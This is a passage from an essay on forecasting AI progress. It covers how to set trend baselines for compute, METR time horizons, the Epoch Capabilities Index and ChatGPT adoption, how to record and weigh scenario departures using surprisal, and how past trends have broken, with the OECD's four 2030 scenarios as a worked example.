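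Holding the level constant is the familiar mistake of expecting the future to resemble the present. Holding the acceleration constant gives superexponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. This may be right, but it's a risky default because the acceleration is a change in the growth rate, and METR's estimates of the growth rate are already imprecise. Small errors in the data therefore produce very different projections. One such curve, the hyperbola, reaches infinity on a particular date.

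Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, by how well they predicted later data. The analysts fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its error over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The four series were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML. On the first three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Several steadily accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data don't determine the exact growth rate. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI adds that the three series that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and that progress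 elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

This supports holding the growth rate constant after the last well-supported change. For the Epoch index, that means adding the same number of points each year, and for the time horizon, it means keeping the doubling time constant. An author who thinks the doubling time will keep shrinking can treat that as a departure from the baseline and argue for it.

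### Adoption, and curves with a ceiling

Adoption can't grow exponentially for long, because it runs out of people. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million weekly users in late 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (Tech.eu, 2025). That is three doublings in about 23 months, or one every 7.7 months. At that pace it would have had about 2.3 billion by late September 2026. *DevDay 2026 Recap* (OpenAI, 2026) reported 1.2 billion across all of OpenAI's products, so ChatGPT alone may have had fewer.

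Someone who had drawn this baseline in October 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of almost two within a year, because the doubling time had risen to about 20 months. A straight line on an ordinary chart, which adds about 30 million users a month, would have been far closer, at 1.16 billion. That success was partly luck, since two data points can't show whether growth is linear or exponential. But there was a warning sign, since three more doublings would have taken ChatGPT to 6.4 billion users by September 2027, more than three quarters of the world's population.

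The usual curve for something with a ceiling is the logistic or S-curve. If *N* is the number of users, *K* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, then

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*).

The term in brackets is the unfilled share of the ceiling. While *N* is tiny compared with the ceiling, this term is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. By the time *N* reaches half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has halved.

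The formula also shows why the ceiling is hard to estimate early on. At 5 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5 percent lower than it was at the start. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, so the growth rate could easily be a fifth lower than the central estimate. Even if time horizons were following an S-curve, the slowdown would probably be indistinguishable from this uncertainty until they reached about a fifth of the ceiling. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, and adds that it has seen no slowing so far.

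An S-curve with any ceiling above 800 million would have fitted the two ChatGPT figures available in October 2025. The third figure makes it possible to estimate the ceiling, and an S-curve through all three levels off at about 1.4 billion. But if the latest count were 1.3 billion instead of 1.2 billion, the ceiling would be 1.65 billion, and if it were 1.1 billion, the ceiling would be about 1.2 billion. New products or new countries could also raise the ceiling itself.

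A trend in a percentage has to level off at or below 100. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints whose authors acknowledge using AI rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August. An exponential through these points would pass 100 percent in November. An S-curve that levels off at 100 percent would reach 73 percent in December, but if half of all mathematicians never use AI or never admit to it, the curve would level off at 50 percent and reach only 46 percent in December. The series also combines two trends, AI use and willingness to acknowledge it, and both may have risen.

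### How wide a band counts as "on trend"

The baseline needs a band around it because measurements won't fall exactly on the line. The band has to account for two kinds of error, which change differently over time.

An error in the *level* multiplies every value by the same factor. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to include the uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That is equivalent to about five months of progress, however far the baseline is extended.

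An error in the *growth rate* compounds. According to Metavert, METR's more recent fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95 percent interval of 104 to 158 days. After one year, a projection using the fast end of that interval is 2.3 times as high as one using the slow end. After two years the ratio is 5, and after three it is 12. A range that wide excludes very little, which is a good reason not to extend a capability baseline much beyond two or three years.

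In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted what the 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the central guess to 24 because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60 percent chance of a value between 15 and 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and by March the forecast already looked much too conservative to Cotra. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is at the very top of the predicted range. Extrapolating from the same starting model with a doubling time of 131 days gives about 42 hours, so the choice of period used to fit the trend mattered more here than the width of the range.

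The baseline's starting point also matters. A line fitted to the index scores of the best reasoning models up to June 2026 reaches about 168 in November. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, and it's not yet clear whether this is a trend break. Starting the baseline at 174 makes the jump permanent, which adds about five months of progress to every later date. Starting from the fitted line is safer until scores from more models confirm the higher level.

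The band also keeps people from mistaking ordinary variation for a break in the trend. Growth in newly sold chip capacity fell from about 6-fold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is clearly a break. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI finds that they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of chips, so for now the trend is still 2.5-fold a year.

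### Trends that can't all continue

Suppose that the compute AI companies use for one purpose, such as running their own research agents, grows 10-fold a year, while their total compute grows 4-fold. If that purpose takes up a tenth of the total today, its share after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = 0.1 × (10/4)^*t*.

The share reaches 100 percent when 2.5^*t* = 10, which is after about 2.5 years. Both trends might look steady until then, but at least one of them has to break. The companies would come under pressure earlier, because after about two years the compute left over for everything else begins to shrink, and they would have to take chips away from paying customers.

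Epoch AI points out that the top labs hold less than half of the world's AI compute, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to grow their compute faster than the total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. If a lab held a tenth of the world's AI compute and grew 4-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would hold all of it in just under five years. Well before then, the lab's growth would have to slow towards that of the total, unless chip production sped up.

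Speeding up production would take a lot of money. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Even if chip sales, measured in computing power, only keep growing 2.5-fold a year while performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, spending has to rise about 1.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2026, spending would reach roughly $4.7 trillion in 2029 and $8 trillion in 2030. The 2030 figure is about a quarter of current annual US economic output.

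When two trends can't both continue, the baseline's author has to decide which one to change and state that choice. It usually makes sense to slow the faster one, because a part can't grow larger than the whole. A scenario writer can speed up the total instead, but that is a departure from the baseline and needs to be justified.

### Limits on scaling to 2030

In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. They measured size in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations in the run, and estimated separately how large a run each constraint would allow. The electricity supply would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, chip production about 9 × 10²⁹, and the stock of training data about 2 × 10³⁰, all with wide margins of error. Electricity was therefore the tightest of these limits, but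 it would still allow a run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's.

The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 was released in July 2025. If the largest runs kept growing 5-fold a year from then, they would reach the limit of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029. The 90 percent interval on the growth rate is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, and even at 4-fold they would reach the limit before 2030.

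In January, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of over 15 million Nvidia H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts. In July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power demand at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. The largest sites are approaching one gigawatt, and a site that size takes about two years to build.

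That building time makes near-term forecasts about data centres unusually easy to check. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. The current record is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, so it would reach 6 million by January 2028 if the trend continued. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million by then. Unless someone is already building a larger site, the doubling time will rise to about 11 months.

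Outsiders tend to forget that time limits the growth of training compute. Companies have increased compute partly by making each training run longer, but few would want to wait more than a year for a model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that runs lengthen 1.4-fold a year and will last a year by about 2029, with an interval of 2026 to 2036. When runs stop lengthening, growth in training compute falls from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, other things being equal.

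Estimates of the data limit are vaguer. Longterm Wiki cites Epoch AI's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. Money may be the nearest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors.

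It seems prudent to end a simple baseline in 2028, because power limits, the length of training runs and the cost of chips all start to constrain the main compute trends in about 2029. Epoch AI still expects those trends to continue through 2030, and that may be right.

### A baseline to start from

The table below combines these choices for scenarios that run to the end of 2028. The ranges for training compute and the time horizon are Epoch AI's and METR's own intervals, and the others are rough judgements based on the figures above. Anyone who reuses the table should update it on a fixed schedule, not whenever a surprising model comes out.

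| Series | Starting point | Baseline | Counts as on trend | Holds as long as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, July 2025 | 5-fold a year | 4-fold to 6-fold a year | companies can finance larger runs and keep lengthening them |
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | third quarter of 2026 = 1 | 2.5-fold a year | 2-fold to 3-fold a year | spending on chips rises about 1.7-fold a year |
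| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100 equivalents, November 2026 | doubles every 9 months | 7 to 11 months | sites get power and open on time |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, best model | 168 on the fitted line, November 2026 | 14 points a year | 12 to 16 points a year, plus or minus 3 points for measurement error | reinforcement learning keeps paying off |
| 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | about 40 hours, September 2026 | doubles every 4 months | 3.4 to 5.2 months | the same, and METR can still measure it |
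| OpenAI's weekly users | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | 400 million more a year | 1.35 to 1.8 billion in September 2027 | new users still outnumber those who leave |

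## Recording, counting and weighing departures

An author who has a baseline can list every point where a scenario departs from it. Each entry should record which series changes, when, by how much, why, and what else changes as a result. The table below lists the departures in an invented scenario in which lenders stop financing new data centres in April 2027.

| Series | Date | Size | Cause | What follows |
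|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | from July 2027 | grows 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold | lenders stop financing new data centres | AI companies have less compute for training |
| Training compute of leading language models | from January 2028 | grows 2-fold a year instead of 5-fold | companies can't get enough chips for larger runs | new models improve more slowly |
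| 50% time horizon on METR's tasks | from July 2028 | doubles every 8 months instead of every 4 | training runs are smaller than planned | AI takes over less software work than the baseline implies |

By the end of 2028, quarterly chip sales are a little under 50 percent of baseline, training compute is at 40 percent, and the time horizon is at about 60 percent.

The name of the series has to be exact. "Time horizon" is too vague, because the 50% and 80% horizons may not keep moving together, and a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thinks they have recently diverged. The date should be when the series starts to depart from the trend, which may be later than the cause. In the example, lenders pull out in April, but chips already ordered keep arriving until the summer.

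The easiest place to look for the cause of a departure is the baseline, which gives a condition for each trend. For example, chip sales stay on trend only while spending on chips rises about 1.7-fold a year, which requires loans.

Authors are most likely to neglect the last column. Futurists sometimes fill it in with a "futures wheel", a diagram with the event at the centre, its direct effects in a ring around it, and their effects in a second ring. The column should also cover series that a reader would expect to change but that stay on trend. OpenAI's user numbers aren't in the table, so they stay on trend, and OpenAI gains another 400 million users a year despite a chip shortage. There may be a good explanation, such as models that need less computing power, but without one the scenario has the same weakness as Mueller's Cold War without nuclear weapons, in which the Cuban missile crisis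 still takes place.

A change in measurement doesn't belong on the list of departures. For example, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise METR's time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. With a doubling time of 7 months, that increase would look like two and a half to four months of progress. If METR adopted the change, the right response would be to redraw the baseline.

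### Counting causes, series or sizes

The scenario about lenders contains one departure if we count causes and three if we count series. The same is true of "Forgetful AI", a scenario variant in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper written for the OECD. In this variant, AI systems make slow progress in learning and memory. They score a point lower than in the main scenario on the OECD's five-point scales for memory, social interaction and problem solving. The last two scores are lower because an assistant that can't remember people or context does worse at both.

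Counting one departure per cause, and none for its consequences, is closest to what historians do when they change one fact and trace what follows. This is how Ferguson could get from British neutrality in 1914 to something like the European Union with one small change. The method also favours large, vague causes. "A breakthrough in AI research" can explain faster progress in any series at any date, so an author who uses it never has to list a second departure.

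A reader can count the series that leave their bands without agreeing with the author about causes. But this method counts a single disturbance several times, and the total depends on how many related series the baseline includes. If the baseline had the 80% time horizon as well as the 50% one, the scenario about lenders would contain four departures. Counting this way also misses changes that offset each other. Suppose chips become scarce but a better training method makes up for it, so capabilities stay on trend. Only the chip series leaves its band, though the scenario depends on both the shortage and the new training method.

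Another approach measures how far a scenario strays from the baseline and for how long. For exponential trends, the natural unit of distance is the doubling. A time horizon that stays one doubling below the baseline for six months would score six "doubling-months", as would one that stays half a doubling below for a year. The score distinguishes a brief dip from a lasting one, but for a permanent change it depends on where the author ends the story. If the horizon drops by one doubling at the start of 2027 and then grows at its old pace, the score is 24 by the end of 2028 and 48 by the end of 2030. Doublings also aren't equally hard, as Fithian found for METR's tasks.

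A more serious problem is that the size of a departure is a poor guide to its probability. It would be ordinary for chip sales to fall 10 percent short of a two-year projection, but if the world's population were 10 percent below its projection in 2028, something would have killed hundreds of millions of people.

### Surprisal

Surprisal measures improbability directly. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of a probability,

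*S* = −log₂ *P*,

and its unit is the bit. An event with a probability of 50 percent has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with 25 percent has 2 bits, and each further bit halves the probability again. The probability of a chain of events is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the surprisals of the steps add up to the surprisal of the chain.

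In one scenario, lenders have a 30 percent chance of pulling out. If they do, training compute has an 80 percent chance of slowing, and if both happen, the time horizon has an 80 percent chance of slowing. In a second scenario, lenders pull out, a treaty caps the size of data centres, and a scandal turns the public against chatbots, and each of these events has an independent 30 percent chance.

| Scenario | First departure | Second | Third | All three | Surprisal |
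|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated departures | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.7% | 5.2 bits |
| Later departures follow from earlier ones | 30% | 80% | 80% | 19% | 2.4 bits |

Both scenarios contain three departures, but the one with connected departures is seven times as probable. It is also twice as probable as a scenario with only two unrelated departures at 30 percent each, which has a probability of 9 percent, or 3.5 bits. A critic who preferred the scenario with fewer departures would therefore choose the less probable one.

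The 80 percent figures are judgements, but the result doesn't depend on getting them exactly right. If both were 60 percent, the chain would have a probability of 11 percent (3.2 bits), and if both were 90 percent, it would have a probability of 24 percent (2.0 bits).

Staying on trend also has a surprisal. If three independent departures each have a 30 percent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 34 percent, which is a surprisal of 1.5 bits. The fairest way to compare a scenario with the baseline is therefore to subtract the baseline's surprisal from the scenario's. For a scenario in which all three departures happen, the difference is 3.7 bits, so the baseline is about 13 times as probable.

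Nobody knows these probabilities. One reader might give the lenders a 30 percent chance of pulling out and another 10 percent, a difference of 1.6 bits. But both can see from the list exactly where they disagree, and they can look up how often lenders to similar industries have pulled out before. Counting departures without weighting them also assumes probabilities, since it treats all departures as equally unlikely, and that is usually a worse guess than estimating each one.

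Surprisal also doesn't measure importance. A scenario with 8 bits of surprisal has a probability of about 0.4 percent, but a government might reasonably prepare for it if it ends in catastrophe.

### The OECD's four scenarios

The OECD paper is a good test because it is mostly built on a single curve. Hobbs and colleagues published it in February 2026, using evidence available up to October 2025. They describe four possible states of AI in 2030, called "Progress Stalls", "Progress Slows", "Progress Continues" and "Progress Accelerates". An annex illustrates them with METR's time horizon for software tasks. All four curves start from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, with a horizon of 26 minutes at 80 percent success and a doubling time of 7 months. "Progress Continues" differs from each of the other three scenarios in one setting.

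There are 58 months between August 2025 and June 2030. If the trend continues, that is time for 58/7, or about 8.3, doublings, and the horizon reaches

26 × 2^(58/7) ≈ 8,100 minutes, or 135 hours.

In "Stalls", the horizon doubles once more, to 52 minutes, and stays there. In "Slows", each doubling takes 30 percent longer than the one before. The first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, a total of 43 of the 58 months. The fifth would take 20 months and is about three quarters complete by mid-2030, so the horizon is about 12 hours. In "Accelerates", each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7), and nearly 17 doublings fit into the period. The horizon passes one month in mid-2029.

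| Scenario | Setting changed | 80% horizon in mid-2030 | Doublings | Distance from "Continues" at its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | growth stops after one doubling | 52 minutes | 1 | 51 months behind |
| Slows | each doubling takes 30% longer | about 12 hours | 4.8 | 25 months behind |
| Continues | none | about 135 hours | 8.3 | none |
| Accelerates | each doubling takes 10% less time | over a month | 16.7 | 59 months ahead |

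Hobbs and colleagues don't extend any curve past one month, because they assume the measure stops being useful there. Without that cap, the "Accelerates" curve would reach about 47,000 hours by mid-2030, or more than 20 working years.

Their month is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is a calendar month of work around the clock. A working month is about 167 hours, so the 135 hours in "Continues" is already close to one. The same convention affects the main text, which gives horizons at 50 percent success. It has AI completing software tasks of 24 days in "Continues", and most readers will probably think of 24 working days, or 192 hours. But GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes, and eight doublings from there give 24 days of 24 hours each, or about 585 hours. Eight doublings take 56 months, so this calculation seems to start in October 2025. Starting in August gives 30 days. (The annex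 also puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at 217 minutes in one place, probably a misreading of METR's 2 hours and 17 minutes, though its table has the correct figure.)

"Stalls", "Slows" and "Accelerates" each contain one departure if we count changed settings. The distances in the table are more informative, and show that "Stalls" is nearly as far from the trend as "Accelerates", even though a plateau is easier to imagine.

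Hobbs and colleagues applied the same settings to seven kinds of task. Counted by series, their capped figures for "Accelerates" and "Continues" differ in only four: scientific questions, software, web navigation and simulated robotics. Mathematics and general computer use pass one month in both scenarios, so the cap hides any difference. For self-driving cars, both scenarios show one day. The distance that a car can drive without help has doubled only about every 20 months, so there is time for only about three more doublings by 2030, and making each 10 percent faster hardly changes the result. The size of the departure that one setting produces therefore ranges from negligible to huge, depending on the series.

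Naming the causes of a departure doesn't establish its size. For "Accelerates", Hobbs and colleagues offer three causes that could work together: larger training runs, new breakthroughs, and AI coding assistants that speed up AI research. They don't derive the figure of 10 percent from these causes, and they call it "relatively arbitrary". They report that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster, in 2034 if it came 3 percent faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration, so the choice of figure moves the date by up to ten years. An arbitrary figure is acceptable in an illustration, but an author who wanted to defend the date would have to estimate, for instance, how much coding assistants shorten each doubling.

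The four scenarios can't be ranked by surprisal, because Hobbs and colleagues assign them no probabilities. They conclude only that the evidence is insufficient to rule any out. A reader who considers all four equally likely would assign each 2 bits of surprisal, while one who gives "Stalls" a 5 percent chance would assign it 4.3 bits. The paper offers a historical analogue for each scenario. For example, the speed of airliners rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. This shows that a plateau can happen, but a single chosen example can't be used to estimate how often plateaus occur.

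### What happened to the starting point

Measured horizons soon exceeded the curves. In February 2026, when the OECD published the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 4 hours on the "Continues" curve. The estimate was very imprecise, but even the bottom of the 95% interval that Cotra reports, 5.3 hours, is above the curve. The gap was smaller at 80% success, where Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 70 minutes and Gemini 3.1 Pro one of 90 minutes, compared with 47 minutes on the curve. Both figures exceed the 52 minutes at which "Stalls" levels off until 2030, so by this measure that scenario had already failed when it was published. METR had moved to a larger set of tasks in January, so the comparison with GPT-5's original score is somewhat rough.

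By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a reported 50% horizon of about 40 hours. For that month, "Continues" gives 8.3 hours and "Accelerates" gives 8.8, because the doubling time in "Accelerates" has barely begun to shorten after 13 months. "Accelerates" doesn't reach 40 hours until September 2027.

The choice of baseline can therefore reverse the direction of a departure. If the horizon starts at 40 hours in September 2026 and doubles every 4 months, it reaches about 4,300 hours at the end of 2028. With a doubling time of 5.2 months, the slowest that still counts as on trend, it reaches about 1,500 hours. In the OECD's "Accelerates" scenario, it reaches about 600 hours. All four OECD scenarios are slowdowns relative to a baseline from late 2026.

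The choice of measure can also determine whether a departure is above or below the baseline. The OECD's "Continues" curve puts the 80% horizon at about an hour and a half in September 2026. For that month, Naam cites an estimate of 26.7 hours derived from benchmark scores, which is 17 times the curve's value. Naam calculates that this estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure for its own internal work, so that figure must be about 12 minutes, an eighth of the curve's value. Only the benchmark estimate is comparable with the curve, because the curve starts from METR's tasks. A scenario about work inside AI companies needs a separate baseline, and the data series for that is still short.

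### Trend impact analysis

Forecasters have had a standard procedure for adding events to an extrapolated trend since the 1970s. Theodore Gordon developed trend impact analysis at The Futures Group, an American consulting firm, and wrote the chapter about it in the Millennium Project's *Futures Research Methodology*, a handbook of forecasting methods. Bishop, Hines and Collins, in *The current state of scenario development*, follow an earlier review in placing it in a school called "probabilistic modified trends". The procedure has five steps:

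1. Fit a curve to the past data and extend it, on the assumption that nothing unprecedented happens.
2. List the events that could push the series off the curve.
3. Estimate how likely each event is in each future period.
4. Estimate the shape of each event's effect: how long the series takes to respond, when the effect is greatest and how large it is then, and when and at what level it settles.
5. Combine the estimates to adjust the curve.

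If *B*(*t*) is the extended curve, *pᵢ*(*s*) is the probability that event *i* happens in period *s*, and *mᵢ*(*t* − *s*) is the proportional effect it has *t* − *s* periods later, then the adjusted value is

*E*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) × [1 + Σᵢ Σₛ *pᵢ*(*s*) × *mᵢ*(*t* − *s*)],

where the inner sum covers all periods up to *t*.

Take AI chip capacity sold per quarter, which starts at 1 in the third quarter of 2026 and reaches 6.25 two years later if it grows 2.5-fold a year. Suppose lenders have a 20 percent chance of pulling out in 2027, which would cut sales by half at the worst point, and new chip factories have a 10 percent chance of opening early, which would raise sales by 20 percent. If both effects are greatest in the third quarter of 2028, the adjusted value is

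6.25 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 5.75.

The 5.75 figure is an average over four possible worlds. Sales are 6.25 if neither event happens, about 3.1 if only the lenders pull out, 7.5 if only the factories open early, and about 4.4 if both happen. The average is useful to someone who has to order equipment for 2028, but a scenario describes only one of these worlds. Scenario writers can therefore use the first four steps to fill in their list of departures and leave out the fifth.

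Averages are especially misleading for exponential trends. If a time horizon is equally likely to double every 4 months or every 8, it grows either 64-fold or 8-fold in two years. The mean is 36-fold, which matches neither case, and the fast case contributes most of it. Analysts often avoid this problem by running the last step as a simulation instead, drawing events at random thousands of times and reporting the range of results.

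The fourth step is the most valuable for AI scenarios because authors tend to have an event change everything at once. Gordon's questions about timing make them consider that chips already on order will still arrive and a model already in training will still be released.

The basic version of the method treats events as independent. Gordon and Olaf Helmer had already worked on that problem in 1966. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, they began by asking whether forecasts could be based on people's ideas about how future events might interact, and first used their approach, cross-impact analysis, in a game for Kaiser Aluminum. Experts estimate each event's probability, then how that probability would change if each of the other events happened. Ten events require 90 of these additional judgements, which is probably why most people avoid cross-impact analysis.

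The approach can reveal inconsistent estimates even in a short chain. In the example about lenders, there is a 30 percent chance that lenders pull out, and an 80 percent chance that training compute slows if they do. Together, these figures imply at least a 24 percent chance that training compute slows. An expert who gives both figures but elsewhere puts the overall chance of a slowdown at 20 percent has contradicted themselves and has to revise one of the three numbers.

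Analysts can add an entry for "something else" to cover events that nobody has thought of, and base its probability on how often similar trends have broken in the past.

### How finely to describe an event

Any count of events depends on how the author describes them. The same development can be recorded as one event, "lenders stop financing data centres", or as several: interest rates rise, a large operator defaults, and banks tighten their rules. An author can therefore lower the count by combining events, and a critic can raise it by splitting them. This is a decisive objection to using a bare count of causes.

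Splitting an event into steps doesn't change its surprisal. Suppose lenders pull out only if a large operator defaults and banks then tighten their rules. The default has a 60 percent chance, and the tightening has a 50 percent chance after a default. The steps have surprisals of 0.74 bits and 1 bit, which add up to 1.74 bits, the same as for a single event with a probability of 30 percent. "Accelerates" can be described as a single changed setting or as more than a dozen successive changes in the growth rate, but its surprisal is the same either way because the curve is the same.

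But surprisal does rise when an author adds detail. If the default is equally likely to come in any month of 2027, specifying March adds 3.6 bits. A detailed scenario would then score far worse than a vague one with the same plot, even though the detail may be what makes it useful. Exact numbers are a bigger problem, because the probability that the doubling time will be precisely 8 months is zero. Only a range can have a finite surprisal, and halving the range adds about 1 bit.

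The best remedy is probably to score only what happens to the baseline's series, using the same grid for every scenario. The grid might consist of the six series, their bands, and half-year periods. A scenario's author would then estimate, for example, the chance that growth in chip sales falls below its band in the second half of 2027 because financing has dried up, regardless of which company defaults or in which month.

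The choice of grid can still affect the ranking. Suppose a trend has a 2 percent chance of breaking in the first half of 2027, 20 percent in the second half, and 13 percent in each half of 2028. The most probable break is in late 2027 if the grid uses half-years, but in 2028 if it uses whole years, by 26 percent to 22. Authors should therefore fix the grid when they fix the baseline, and treat scenarios that swap places on a slightly different grid as equally probable.

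## How often trends break and how well extrapolation has predicted

The less often trends break in a particular way, the more explanation a scenario needs for departing from the trend in that way. A fairly ordinary argument is enough if comparable trends break about once every five years, but it has to be exceptionally good if they break once in a thousand years. Both rates have some support, because sudden jumps and changes of pace are very different events.

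### Sudden jumps

For *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), Katja Grace and colleagues searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. The project was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, and the team updated it until 2020. They collected around ninety suggestions of possibly abrupt changes, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, and examined 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

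They measured each jump in years of past progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. If an invention now takes it to 800, it has gained 200 units, or 100 years of progress at the old rate, in only five years, so the invention arrived 95 years early. They recorded jumps of more than ten years and called those of a century or more "large". They called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point fell well outside it.

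| | More than 10 years | A century or more | A century or more, and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 12 |

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, increased the speed of messages across the ocean by as much as about 2,100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per weight of explosive. But some celebrated breakthroughs didn't cause a jump of even ten years. Penicillin caused none that large in American deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, caused none in the contest's error rates, although that comparison rests on only two years of earlier results. The ratings of chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without a ten-year jump.

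The number of jumps depends partly on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per weight, but there is no clear sign that they made explosives more cost-effective. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six trends that came closer to what the product was for, such as cotton ginned per person per day. The samples are small, but jumps seem less common in a product's usefulness than in its single features.

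The number of breaks also depends on the curve used to extrapolate the trend. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships from 1637 to 1876 shows eleven jumps if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one fits a hyperbola. Some of the breaks in any such list therefore reflect a badly chosen baseline.

AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because the team picked trends that they expected to contain jumps. The chance of a large robust jump during a two-year scenario also differs by a factor of nearly a hundred depending on whether it is estimated from jumps per year or jumps per data point. On average, each trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, which gives a chance of 0.2 percent over two years, or 9 bits of surprisal. But 1.4 percent of new data points were large robust jumps, and Epoch AI lists 13 record-setting reasoning models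 in the 21 months to June 2026. At that pace there would be about 15 in two years, and the chance that at least one was a large robust jump would be 19 percent, or 2.4 bits.

The jumps are also larger than those in almost any AI scenario. At 14 points a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index would be 140 points, more than the gap between the weakest model Epoch AI has scored (about 50) and the best (174). The study is a good reason to doubt the few scenarios that do include such a jump, since jumps that large were uncommon even among trends chosen because they looked abrupt.

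### Changes of pace

AI scenarios more often depend on a change in the growth rate. AI Impacts noticed several such changes, though it didn't set out to count them. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of book production in western Europe fell from 104 years to 43. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after a new material arrived in 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

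Trends in the AI baseline have changed pace roughly once every five years per series. This estimate comes from four changes in about twenty series-years, covering five series from 2023 to 2026: training compute, chip capacity, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and OpenAI's user numbers. Growth in chip capacity slowed from 6-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Growth in the index and the time horizon sped up in 2024, and user growth slowed between late 2025 and late 2026. Only training compute kept growing at roughly the same pace throughout.

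At that rate, a series has about a one-in-three chance of changing pace within two years, a surprisal of 1.6 bits. This estimate is rough because it rests on only four events, and the true rate could be a third as high or twice as high. The index and the time horizon measure related things and probably sped up for the same reason, but counting them as one series barely changes the rate.

Even so, it is a rough guide to what a scenario's author needs to explain. It is fairly normal for one trend to speed up or slow down within two years. The direction of the change is harder to explain, because two of the four changes were upwards and two were downwards.

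### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

Kahn and Wiener's projection of world population was only 4 percent off, but their forecasts of technical innovations did poorly. Their 1967 book *The Year 2000* lists a hundred innovations that they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reports that a panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely, meaning that the innovation had arrived by the end of the century.

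Albright sorted the list into nine fields, and accuracy varied widely between them. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, which is above the overall figure. This is probably because computing had a steady, measurable trend that most of the other fields lacked. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, so anyone who expected that to continue could estimate what would become affordable.

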